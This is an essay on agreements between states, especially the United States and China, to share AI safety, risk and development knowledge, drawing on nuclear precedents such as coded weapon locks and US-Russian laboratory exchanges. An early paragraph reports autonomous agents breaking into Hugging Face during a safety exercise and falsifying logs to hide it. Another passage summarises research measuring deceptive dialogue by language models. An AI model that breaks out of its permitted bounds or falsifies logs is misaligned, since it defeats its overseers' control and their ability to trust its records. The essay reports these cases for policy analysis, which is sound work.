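# Agreements between states to share knowledge about AI: research, risks, development and safety technology

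## What states could share about AI, and why rivals would

A knowledge-sharing agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement, binding or not, in which states promise to give each other specified information or know-how about AI. The main precedents come from nuclear technology. Some modest forms of sharing already exist for AI. Government institutes of allied countries test AI models together, and scientists from about thirty countries have written a joint assessment of the risks. Sharing between rivals is much harder. In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for messages about dangerous AI incidents. Yet President Trump has made clear that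 he does not want to share the American technological lead with China, according to Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Those two positions are compatible only if governments can separate knowledge that makes AI safer from knowledge that makes it more powerful. Much of the debate about sharing is over how far they can do this. Judging an agreement requires knowing what the parties shared and withheld, why each of them agreed, what leaked or what they feared would leak, and how each could tell whether the other kept its word.

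### Four kinds of knowledge

Safety research covers methods and findings on making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they do. A typical example is *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* by Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025). They had language models talk to each other in pairs, for instance as the seller of a house, who knows its true features, and a buyer who does not. After each of the seller's turns, they estimated what the buyer now believed and measured how far those beliefs were from the facts. Further training to reduce this gap cut deception by 77.6 per cent compared with other models trained to follow instructions. The paper gives the formula and the training method, so a laboratory in any country can try them.

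Risk knowledge is information about dangers, such as incidents, test results, threat assessments and dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that plan and act with little human oversight) built on models by the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. They also falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, VOA reported, citing Reuters. From a full report, another government could learn what the agents were able to do, how they got out, and which signs revealed them.

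Development knowledge covers the designs, data, training methods and engineering practice needed to build a capable system. A complete training recipe would set out the mixture of data, the order of the training stages, many numerical settings and ways to fix a run that goes wrong. Companies at the frontier guard such recipes, but parts of them become public. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's research institute in China, published the design of deep residual networks, in which each block of a network adds its output to its own input and so has to learn only a correction. This made it possible to train much deeper networks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite it as an example of an American investment in China that advanced the whole field.

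Safety technology is a usable device, program or procedure that makes a system less dangerous. A simple example is a misuse filter, which screens what goes into a model or comes out of it and blocks content such as a request for help with a weapon. Several firms already sell monitoring products that do this, including Microsoft with Azure AI Content Safety. Filters can also be applied earlier, to training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, calls for developers to share filters that keep weapons-related text out of that data. It describes careful data filtering as the safeguard hardest to remove from an open-weight model, one whose learned numbers anyone may download. A filter differs from research in that the recipient can install it without understanding why it works.

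### Where the kinds run together

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of a method that belongs to more than one kind. People rate a model's answers, and developers then train the model towards answers that earn higher ratings. Since raters mark down both abusive and useless answers, the procedure made chatbots less harmful and much more helpful. Bucknall and colleagues use it to illustrate a "capability externality", a gain in what a system can do that comes as a side effect of work on its safety. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that developers can also use RLHF to instil different values, from respect for freedom and equality to the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party, depending on what the raters believe. RLHF is not a complete safety method, since Abdulhai and colleagues measured deception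 at an average rate of 43 per cent in models trained with it.

RAND, an American policy research institute, describes two less direct ways that safety work can leak useful capabilities. A test that measures how well a model can assist a cyberattack can also be used to train a model for cyberattacks. And research into the inner workings of models, which scientists pursue mainly to establish that a model is safe, has in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer. These designs are especially useful to developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese firms are under American export controls. Bucknall and colleagues note that telling a model to "think step by step", which helps evaluators find the upper limit of its abilities, is now part of the built-in prompts of some commercial models because it improves their performance.

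Researchers have proposed ways to distinguish safety research from research that advances general capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that anyone proposing a safety method also measure its effect on proxies for general capability, such as accuracy in recognising images. Some methods for detecting anomalous inputs meet that standard because they improve safety without much improving general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) applies the same idea to safety benchmarks. If scores on a safety test rise and fall with general capability, a better score may show only that the model is more capable, and a developer who reports it as progress on safety is misleading people.

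Labelling a research programme "safety" does not settle what a rival would gain from it, which complicates a treaty. Somebody would have to examine the items one by one, and even a careful measurement of today's capability gains would miss later effects. Another team could turn an insight from the research into a better design two years later. A government that trusts its systems more may also put them into weapons and other critical uses sooner, a change in behaviour that RAND compares to fitting a car with seatbelts and brakes.

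### Neighbouring arrangements

Proposals for international cooperation on AI often combine sharing knowledge with other goals. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts the proposed institutions into seven models and treats joint research, the distribution of benefits and the enforcement of rules separately, a distinction that is also useful here.

Benefit sharing gives other states access to the gains from AI, such as models, computing power, money or skills, often in return for joining an agreement. A country that receives free use of a model over the internet may learn nothing about how to build one. Inspection also transfers information, but the inspecting state collects it to check whether the other is keeping a promise. In joint research, the partners produce new knowledge together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025)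 describes one such proposal, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory that would develop all models trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and would also study safety. Its members would not have to negotiate over which findings to share, but they would have to agree in advance on which people to admit and what knowledge those people could take home.

That last worry concerns tacit knowledge, skill that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. The testing of AI models depends on such knowledge, even though code and data are themselves written down. Scholefield and colleagues report that specialists regard evaluation as an immature science or even an art, in which changing the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score considerably. A state can therefore share a table of scores much more easily than the ability to produce trustworthy ones. According to *The Nuclear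 Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding found a similar pattern in nuclear safety, where the transfer of more complex technologies depends more on close technical cooperation and on trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive matters along the way.

Whether knowledge is written or tacit affects what form an agreement can take. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that acknowledge common views or pursue common goals separately, and "collaboration" for parties that pursue common goals jointly. The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed shared aims for AI, was coordination. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. States that only coordinate can still exchange written knowledge, but sharing tacit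 knowledge requires collaboration, which puts specialists from both countries in the same room and is harder to get approved between rivals.

### Why a rival would share anything

Bucknall and colleagues, 22 authors at universities and policy institutes, use game theory and historical cases to identify four reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology. They do not claim that the list is complete.

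States cannot manage some risks alone. Criminals work across borders, so the United States and China have agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Other risks shrink only if every state holds back, which is why the two countries reached an understanding in November 2024 that humans, not AI, would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues add a commercial argument, noting that Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but still collaborate on safety information because a few notorious accidents anywhere could put the public off the technology worldwide.

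A state that is ahead may also want its rival to be safer out of self-interest. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The designs did not enlarge the Soviet arsenal, and the United States had reason to share them because an accidental war would have destroyed both countries.

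Rivals also share knowledge to reduce uncertainty, because states that cannot see what the other is doing tend to prepare for the worst. The Open Skies Treaty addressed this by letting members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew what it would see and what it would show. The remaining motive is to pool money and talent. The International Space Station combined American and Russian abilities, and the ITER fusion project spreads a cost that no member wanted to bear alone, although it is nine years behind schedule and private companies may overtake it. Pooling is most valuable when the partners are good at different things. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) takes this principle from European Union guidance on research between competitors and applies it to AI companies.

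These motives support sharing some of the four kinds of knowledge more than others. Cross-border dangers and mutual suspicion give states reason to exchange knowledge about risks. A state that leads in AI has reason to give safety technology to a follower because it benefits if the follower is safer. States can also pool the costs of safety research by doing it jointly. Only cost-sharing extends naturally to development knowledge, and it is a weak motive between two powers that can each fund development alone and would each prefer to win.

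The historical cases illustrate the motives but do not test them, because states cooperated in every one. RAND's account includes some failures. Circumstances also favoured American help with nuclear safety for China and Pakistan, but the lack of earlier contact between specialists hindered it, so a shared interest was evidently not enough.

### What the giver risks

The same 22 authors name four dangers in cooperating with a rival on AI safety. One is that the work might, as a side effect, advance the global frontier of AI capability, including harmful capabilities. A state could regret this even if both partners gained equally, because it thinks the capability is dangerous in anyone's hands or wanted to be the only state with it.

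Another danger is that the rival gains more from sharing. This mostly concerns the leader, which has less to learn. One reply is that secrecy is futile because China's researchers are skilled and will sooner or later find most of what Americans find. RAND concedes some truth in this but answers that a lead of even a few months could matter a great deal, particularly if progress in the leading laboratories speeds up. The value of a secret therefore depends on how fast AI is expected to advance, and people who disagree about that will disagree about sharing. Political tensions also make sharing harder. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of others. China called the charge groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert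 system for AI safety*.

Cooperation can also expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. Estimating what an AI-driven cyberattack could do to a country's digital infrastructure requires knowing where that infrastructure is weak, and testing whether an AI system can help with biological or nuclear weapons involves equally guarded information. Incident reports pose the same problem, since an honest account of how an agent escaped also describes the defences it got past.

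Finally, a partner may use the access to do harm. It could plant a backdoor, a hidden way in, in a tool that both sides build, or use shared computers for other purposes. Safety technology carries this risk, unlike a research paper, because using a rival's filter means running the rival's program inside one's own system. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that partners openly develop the tools that verify compliance and pay outsiders who find flaws in them. They also rate particular research areas against the four dangers, and the results differ considerably between areas.

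RAND cautiously concludes that the United States should begin with matters that are hardly technical, such as risk management procedures, thresholds of dangerous behaviour and incident reporting. As of January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, so American officials designing their own reporting scheme could also learn from China's experience.

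### What an agreement adds to open publication

Much safety research, including the work on deceptive dialogue, is free to read. A treaty requiring states to exchange published papers would achieve nothing, so the case for an agreement depends on knowledge that is not published.

Laboratories and governments choose not to publish some of what they know about AI, such as internal test results, methods that failed and attacks that nearly succeeded. The clearest gap is in data on incidents. Bucknall and colleagues observe that the existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, although incidents that never reach the press may be crucial for estimating risk. Closing the gap would take a common definition of an incident and rules on who must report to whom, and which types and sizes of event they must report.

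Authors also choose when to publish. If an AI agent is loose on foreign networks, a message within hours could let the other government disconnect a hospital before the damage spreads. An account published six months later would be too late to help. Only an agreement can create a duty to notify by a deadline. Early access to a model has a similar advantage over publication. The institutes that examined o1 before its release could look for dangers while there was still time to act on them, which a reader of the eventual report could not do.

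States could also help each other apply the knowledge they share, which is the easiest addition to overlook. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already existed. This supports an agreement that sends people as well as documents, so that recipients learn to use a method as well as read about it. But it is also a reason not to expect much from sharing. Developers who neglect methods they know do not lack knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues call for stronger incentives and accountability to get good practice adopted.

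Governments can share only the knowledge they have, and companies hold most of it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he expects that Washington and Beijing would each first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Only then could the two agree on a threshold for notifying each other and find technical staff to run the exchange. The Straits Times cites the private sector's absence from the talks as one reason to doubt that the proposed alert system will work.

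## Sharing a safety device with a rival: locks on nuclear weapons

Governments have shared safety technology with an enemy before. The best-known case is the permissive action link, a coded lock for nuclear weapons. The United States began putting these locks on its own weapons in the 1960s, and over the next four decades it had to decide whether to help the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan do the same. It gave the Soviet Union some help and refused China, while reports about Pakistan contradict each other.

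### How the lock works

The US government defines a permissive action link as a device, in or attached to a nuclear weapon system, that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code or combination. The earliest versions were little more than locks, some of them mechanical, that engineers added to the control and firing systems. They would delay a thief, but someone with time and skill might work around them. Some later designs store the values the weapon needs to fire, such as the timing of its detonators, only in encrypted form, so the bomb cannot explode properly without the code. Other mechanisms make the weapon misfire and destroy itself if an intruder gets past the remaining protections.

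The important change for sharing is how much the lock's designer must know about the weapon. An adviser can explain a combination lock without having seen the bomb it will protect, but one who helps to encrypt firing values needs some idea of what those values are and where the weapon uses them. Weapons designers guard that information closely.

The United States first intended the locks for nuclear weapons on its own side. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy them for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, for American and allied forces alike, as the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records. American planners expected Soviet forces to overrun parts of West Germany early in a war, and those forces could have captured weapons stationed there. The American military had long resisted the locks because it feared losing its independence and worried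 that a faulty lock would disable a warhead in a crisis.

A rival that fits locks to its nuclear weapons loses no military strength, because its leaders can still launch whenever they choose. The locks only prevent launches by rogue officers, which Washington had as much reason to fear as Moscow did.

### What the Soviet Union received

Accounts differ over what the United States shared with the Soviet Union about the locks in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues write that it shared basic designs. RAND writes that it shared the technology, but does not name the officials involved or any document they handed over. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007), American officials told The New York Times in 2007 that the United States "has shared ideas—but not technologies" for such safeguards. The newspaper did not make clear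 which country or period they meant.

The dates support the modest reading. Kennedy's June 1962 order required an addition to the Atomic Energy Commission's budget, so the American programme was still in its early stages. Whatever Moscow learned in those years probably concerned the simplest generation of locks. The most useful thing a Soviet engineer could learn was that the Americans thought coded locks practical and worth paying for. Drawings would have saved some work, but the Soviet Union could already build hydrogen bombs and was capable of designing a combination lock without them.

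The United States had little need to check whether Soviet commanders followed the suggestion. If they ignored it, Americans were in no more danger than before. Checking matters more in most arms agreements, because a state that complies loses something when the other side cheats.

### China's two requests

China asked for help about twenty years later. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how the request reached Washington. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. Harold Agnew, an earlier director, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take home rock samples, which he gave to Los Alamos to analyse. They also asked for American help with permissive action links, and Agnew carried the request back. Officials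 at the Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

The legal reason looks weak in China's case. The treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping states without nuclear weapons acquire them, but it defines a nuclear power as any state that exploded a device before 1967, and China had done so in 1964. A lock also does not help anyone make a bomb. The officials may have read the treaty more strictly than its text requires, or they may have preferred to give a legal reason rather than a political one, but Hecker does not settle which.

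Chinese specialists raised weapons safety again in 1994, during the exchanges between weapons laboratories that grew out of such visits, and were now also interested in safety built into the weapon itself. Hecker and his colleagues had concluded from their conversations that China's designers put reliability first and depended on careful handling for safety. Chinese warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design property that ensures an accidental explosion starting at any single point in the conventional explosive produces no significant nuclear yield. They also seemed to lack insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. Hecker recommended cooperation on weapons safety, but the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials. Most officials in Washington were worried about Chinese espionage and possible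 Chinese links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea.

The refusal of 1982 may have achieved little. Hecker's team suggested in a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy that China might already have received help with locks from Russia. If so, China got the technology anyway and Washington lost whatever influence it would have gained by helping. Otherwise, Chinese weapons had gone another twelve years without protection that the Americans knew how to provide. Scientists at Los Alamos could only guess which was true, although they had seen more of the Chinese programme than almost any other foreigners.

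### Help for Pakistan and its limits

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the administration of President George W. Bush began a secret programme to help Pakistan's ruler, General Pervez Musharraf, secure his nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the administration had spent almost $100 million on the programme in six years. The newspaper had known details for more than three years but withheld them at the administration's request. An earlier article by Steve Coll in The New Yorker had described equipment on offer, such as high-grade fencing and Kevlar blankets.

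Officials argued over whether to include permissive action links. CJR explains that American and international rules often allow the transfer of equipment that has some use outside nuclear weapons, such as fences and radiation detectors, and forbid the transfer of equipment that has none. Experts agree that a permissive action link's only use is to protect a nuclear weapon, so it falls into the forbidden group. Some officials also feared that bending the rules for Pakistan would weaken the American case, based on the non-proliferation treaty, against Iran's nuclear programme.

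Reports conflict over what the administration finally did. Coll and The New York Times wrote that the government had found the transfer of lock equipment legally problematic. NBC reported in 2004 that the United States was helping Pakistan to develop authorisation codes, and its producer Robert Windrem later wrote that Americans had secretly provided technology and training for this in 2003. He told CJR that specialists from the two countries had held "table top" discussions of how the locks work. The accounts are compatible if the Americans explained the device but handed over no hardware. It is unclear whether even that was legal. George Bunn, a lawyer who helped to draft the treaty, thought its text left the matter open but was fairly confident that other American and international rules would prohibit such talks.

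Pakistan did not want anyone to think it had let the Americans near its weapons. Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) carries a Foreign Office statement that rejected the New York Times story as "distorted and exaggerated" and insisted that Pakistan's "red lines" had always been clear. The statement described the contacts as an effort to learn from the best practices of other countries. Musharraf faced violent anti-American opposition at home, which was reason enough for discretion. An American-made lock could also contain a hidden means of disabling the Pakistani warhead it was built into, and Pakistan would have found it hard to prove that it did not. A government with that fear will listen to an explanation of how the lock works but build the device itself.

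### Does complexity explain who received help?

Jeffrey Ding's article *Keep Your Enemies Safer* gives a technical explanation for this uneven record. A government can share a simple safety device as an idea. It tells the rival that the device exists and roughly how it works, the rival's engineers build their own, and neither side sees the other's weapons. Sharing a complex device requires close cooperation and trust, because some of the know-how is tacit and the device has to fit a particular weapon. Specialists who help fit it may learn things about weapons that the other side wanted to hide.

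The Soviet case fits this well, at least if Washington conveyed little more than the idea. So do the Chinese overtures of 1994. One-point safety and insensitive explosive are features of the warhead's design, and an adviser could probably not help with them without discussing the warhead. China's tests show how close safety work can come to weapons development. Its scientists told the Americans that they needed a few more nuclear tests before a test ban to improve safety. Hecker, drawing on a history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, reports that a test in July 1996 demonstrated insensitive explosive. But a test in October 1994 demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later enabled China to put several on one missile. An American adviser would have had trouble helping with safety without also helping China develop more advanced warheads.

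The Americans also gained information, as Ding's argument would predict. A state that asks a rival for safety help has to reveal its weaknesses, and the Chinese, in discussing safety, gave Los Alamos reason to think that their warheads lacked particular protections.

Ding's argument does not explain the 1982 refusal as easily. China was asking for help with a kind of device that the United States had apparently been willing to describe to its main enemy twenty years earlier, and the officials who refused cited the law, not the device's complexity. The argument could still hold if China wanted one of the advanced locks, which would have required closer work, but Hecker does not say which version China wanted. The treaty offers a simpler explanation. The United States signed it in 1968, after the Soviet Union had learned about the locks but before China and Pakistan asked for help or were offered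 it. Because the locks also became more complex over the same period, these cases cannot show how much of the later reluctance came from the technology and how much from the law.

Hecker's account also casts doubt on RAND's view that earlier contact between specialists made the difference between the Soviet case and the other two. American and Soviet scientists had met at large conferences in Geneva in 1955 and 1958, but those were about civilian nuclear science, and the two countries' weapons laboratories began their programme of direct cooperation only after the Soviet Union dissolved. Chinese scientists had already been visiting Los Alamos, since 1978, when they made their request, and they made it to a former director whom they had just shown round their test site. If contact had decided the matter, China should have found it easier to get help than the Soviet Union did. It seems more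 likely that contact is necessary for sharing complex technology but makes little difference for a simple device, because a government can describe one to specialists its own have never worked with and may still refuse to share it with those they know.

Windrem likewise told CJR that any country able to build a nuclear weapon can easily manufacture the locks, so it makes no difference to security whether a state shares the idea or the device. This is plausible for a basic lock, but less so for one that encrypts the firing values and has to resist an intruder who understands the weapon.

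### A safer weapon is easier to deploy

Another reason American officials kept the locks from Pakistan, according to RAND, was that they feared better control over launch would encourage Pakistan to hold its weapons at higher readiness, raising the total danger even though each weapon was safer.

American experience gives this fear some support. Once the locks were in place, the United States could spread its weapons more widely in Europe and still keep control of them. Kennedy's order covered weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed". The best reply to the objection is that many of the weapons were already in the field and would have stayed there unlocked. If a government is going to deploy its weapons anyway, a lock makes everybody safer. But if a government keeps its weapons in storage because it does not trust its own control over them, a lock creates danger by removing its reason for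 holding back. Anyone deciding whether to share must therefore estimate what the rival would do without the device, which depends on the rival's politics and military plans.

The strength of the objection also depends on the kind of safety technology. A fence protects a weapon only in storage, so it gives nobody a reason to move the weapon out, whereas a lock protects it anywhere. The objection therefore applied less to the equipment that the law allowed Washington to give Pakistan than to the lock that the law barred it from sharing.

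RAND applies the objection to AI and describes three ways safer Chinese systems could harm the United States. China might become a stronger competitor. It might put systems that are slightly safer but still unreliable into military use, where they could set off a crisis. Or it might come to depend on them so heavily that an accident would have effects beyond its borders. The reply from the nuclear case applies only partly to AI. Companies in both countries are already deploying AI widely, so a safeguard will often protect systems that people would use anyway. But in military use, distrust of the technology may be part of what still holds commanders back.

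### Explaining an AI safeguard without revealing the model

Ding's distinction suggests judging AI safeguards by how much a developer would have to disclose about a system to explain what protects it. A filter that screens requests and answers requires the least disclosure. It is separate from the model, much as an early lock was an addition to the bomb, so an engineer can explain it without mentioning the model's design, size or training. The filter's details are more sensitive. To train a filter to recognise requests for help with a weapon, a developer has to collect examples of them, and that collection is itself a guide to dangerous questions. The settings that determine what the filter blocks would also help an attacker find what it lets through. Two rivals could share the method and each make their own examples and settings.

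Safeguards inside the model are closer to the later locks. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or remove weapons-related text from the data before training begins. These methods are easy to describe, but an engineer who wants to use them well will ask which documents to remove, at what stage to train for refusal and how much performance the model loses. Full answers would draw on the training recipe, which is development knowledge.

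The AI safeguards that are easiest to explain are also the easiest for a thief to leave behind. A stolen bomb still has its lock, but a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the filter that its developer placed around it. Filtering the training data is valuable partly because it shapes the weights themselves, so its effects remain in a stolen copy. Sharing an outside filter does little good if the recipient cannot protect its weights.

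The basic protections for model weights are ordinary computer security measures applied to a very valuable file. Developers can encrypt the weights in storage, limit how much data leaves the machines that hold them and require two people to approve access. A developer can explain these measures without revealing how its model works or how it was trained. It cannot safely describe its own arrangements in full, because a thief needs to know which machines hold the weights and who can reach them. But it can share the general principles without those details, and a rival could apply them on its own.

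The greater difficulty is that a government may not want its rival to secure its models well. The lock on a Soviet weapon guarded against people whom Washington also feared. Good security around a Chinese model would keep out criminals and terrorists, but also American intelligence agencies that wanted to know what the model could do. American companies, in turn, have to treat the Chinese state as a possible thief, so they have reason to say little about their defences. The two countries share an interest only in preventing theft by third parties. That interest grows as models become more dangerous, because a criminal group could then do serious harm with weights stolen from whichever country guarded them worst.

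A recipient would also have Pakistan's problem with any security software from a rival that its own engineers could not inspect and rebuild.

### RAND's advice on China

RAND cites the locks as a precedent, but in January 2025 it preferred to begin talks with China on topics that are barely technical. Officials could discuss risk management, incident reporting and "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises specified precautions if a model reaches a specified capability. They could also compare experience of running a safety institute. Even meetings that only restate points of agreement could let American and Chinese specialists get to know one another, in case their governments later need to cooperate on something more serious. China had no official counterpart to the American AI Safety Institute at the time, but RAND did not regard this as an obstacle because several Chinese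 institutions were doing similar work.

This advice divides topics by whether they are technical, while Ding's argument divides them by how much contact and disclosure they require. The two tests can give different results. The idea of a coded lock was technical, but the United States could share it without revealing how its bombs worked. A discussion of when a model's capabilities become dangerous sounds like policy, but it may not get far unless someone describes test results. RAND also acknowledges that some non-technical help could make China more ready to deploy its systems.

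Its rule is easier to apply because an official doesn't need to understand the technology. Ding's test requires someone who knows each safeguard well enough to judge what explaining it would reveal. But a government that follows the simpler rule will also withhold the principle of an external misuse filter, which is about the closest AI equivalent of the early lock.

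## Exchanges between American, Soviet, Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories

From 1988, the United States sent weapons scientists abroad, which it did not need to do to describe a coded lock to the Soviet Union. They worked with people whose job was to design weapons for use against the United States. They measured a nuclear explosion in Soviet Kazakhstan, worked with Russian institutes on warhead safety for ten years, and worked with Chinese institutes on protecting nuclear material for about four years. Each time, the participants had to help the other side without revealing how their own weapons worked.

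### Measuring a bomb on the other side's test site

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. In 1987 a dispute over verification was still holding up its ratification. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal Science, explains that the negotiators had relied on seismology. Stations outside the testing country record the waves an explosion sends through the ground, and scientists estimate its yield from the size of the waves.

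The estimate depends on the rock under the test site, which nobody outside the Soviet Union knew well. For larger tests, seismologists could be 95 per cent confident that their estimate was within a factor of about 1.5 of the true yield, so an estimate of 150 kilotons could come from a test of anything between 100 and 225. Earlier American governments had accepted this margin of error, but the Reagan administration wanted to use a hydrodynamic method, which measures the shock wave close to the bomb. Engineers lower a cable into the ground near the weapon. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses show how much of the cable is left from moment to moment. The faster the shock wave travels, the larger the explosion. Using this method on another country's test requires engineers to work with their instruments next to that country's nuclear weapon.

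The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to conduct a Joint Verification Experiment. The United States exploded a device in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union exploded one near Semipalatinsk in September. President Reagan said on the day of the Nevada test that scientists from each country would measure the yield at the other's site and then discuss the results (Reagan Library, 1988). Because both teams measured the same explosions, they could check one method against another. Explosions of known size also help seismologists calibrate a test site. At a well-calibrated site, the uncertainty in their estimates would fall to a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 150 kilotons would mean a yield of between about 115 and 195 kilotons.

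The measuring cables could also pick up electromagnetic signals from the bomb, and the Soviet side worried that these would reveal details of its design. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) includes the memories of participants from both countries. Evgeny Avrorin, of the Soviet weapons institute at Snezhinsk, recalled that his side at first found it hard even to state its concern without giving away the secret. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which let the Americans measure the yield without learning about the design.

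The treaty was ratified in 1990. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, an archive on the collaboration, credits the experiment with making ratification possible. Relations between the superpowers were improving quickly by then, so it is hard to say how much the experiment contributed. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Six years after the experiment, as Russia's minister of atomic energy, he signed the agreement on warhead safety.

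Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a precedent for cooperation on AI safety, though it was a very narrow one. Each side learned how the other measured a yield and how large one particular explosion was, but not how to build a better bomb. Each side also made the measurement itself, so neither had to take the other's word for anything important.

### Warhead safety with Russia

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had to move thousands of warheads and dismantle many of them while its weapons institutes were desperately short of money. Washington feared theft and accidents, and Russian designers also wanted help. Rady Ilkaev of the weapons institute at Sarov told Hecker's roundtable that the Chernobyl disaster had convinced most of them that safety required both organisation and technical devices that reduced the effect of human error, and the Americans were ahead in these devices.

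In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked for a private discussion about dismantling warheads. No agreement covered the subject, and the governments took two years to negotiate one, but they let the laboratories talk in the meantime. The Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* describes four symposia on sensitive but unclassified matters between October 1993 and March 1994, two in each country. By the end of September 1993 the laboratories had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in total.

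The formal *Agreement on the Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety and Security* (1994), usually called WSSX, covered safety during dismantlement and the protection of warheads "through external means". It also provided for joint advice on what either country should allow to be published about warhead design, since both wanted to keep such information from everyone else. Because of the phrase "external means", much of the work dealt with containers, vehicles and buildings rather than the inside of the weapon.

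The parties could exchange only unclassified information. Either could still mark an item as sensitive, and the recipient then had to limit how many people saw it and keep it from third countries. A steering committee approved topics by consensus, so any member could block one. Its members came from the American energy and defence departments and the Russian atomic energy and defence ministries. The agreement gave neither government a way to inspect how the other used the information. Both promised to use it only for the agreement's purposes and to settle disagreements by consultation.

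According to Olga Vorontsova of the Sarov institute, Russian and American specialists sorted information into three groups under these rules. They could never exchange the first, could share the second only with each other, and could share the third with anyone. She counted the procedures for handling the second group among the programme's achievements.

The exchange grew large. The Snezhinsk institute's list of contracts with American laboratories, under WSSX and related programmes, runs to more than 14 pages. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the two countries added more than 36 projects on detecting and responding to nuclear terrorism, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*. One of the most successful projects developed sensors that monitor the condition of a warhead inside its container during storage or transport by truck or train. Russian engineers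 built one such system and Sandia National Laboratories built another. Each side tested the other's system and found that the two did much the same job. The Russian defence ministry let the project team try the Russian version at one of its own sites.

Progress was slower on dismantlement, the subject the Russians had first raised. The laboratories held their only workshop on dismantlement safety in June 2000, more than seven years after that first conversation. There, specialists from Lawrence Livermore explained how they used the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide to remove explosive stuck to other parts of a warhead. The Russians said the United States had given them a gift.

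The United States was less willing to share computers. Russian officials believed that the US energy secretary had promised them modern high-speed computers, but the State and Commerce departments did not allow the transfer, which strained relations for years. Such computers can help maintain old warheads without nuclear tests, and they can also help design new ones.

Alongside WSSX, the two countries worked on securing the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in weapons. The government programme began in 1993 and direct work between laboratories in 1994, according to *Improving U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* in Issues in Science and Technology. The work was as much aid as exchange, and American spending on threat reduction in the former Soviet Union grew from $400 million to over $900 million a year, according to *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (Woolf, 2005),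 a report for the US Congress. Even so, specialists judged early in 2005 that less than half the job of securing Russia's material was done.

The governments let WSSX expire that year, and the participants disagree about why. Several Americans told the roundtable that the programme had lost its focus. It began with safety and security at the weapons laboratories, then expanded to arms control and other institutes. Rodion Voznyuk of Snezhinsk recalled that the authorities rejected joint computer modelling of dismantlement because it came too close to secrets, and that in 2003 politicians told the institutes to sign no new contracts. American requests for additional documents on liability and intellectual property hindered attempts to revive the work. The 1994 text barred a recipient from suing the other side over damage caused by shared information, but by the 2000s the programme had moved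 well beyond exchanging information.

### A device that shows only yes or no

When the two governments renewed WSSX in 2000, they added cooperation on dismantlement in deliberately ambiguous language. This allowed the laboratories to study how one country could confirm that the other was destroying warheads. This kind of work led to the information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and reveals only whether it passes an agreed test.

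If Russia declared that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon, an American inspector could check with a radiation detector beside the container, because plutonium's radiation depends on its mixture of isotopes. But the full measurement would also reveal the material's age, mass and composition, and Russian law protected some of those facts.

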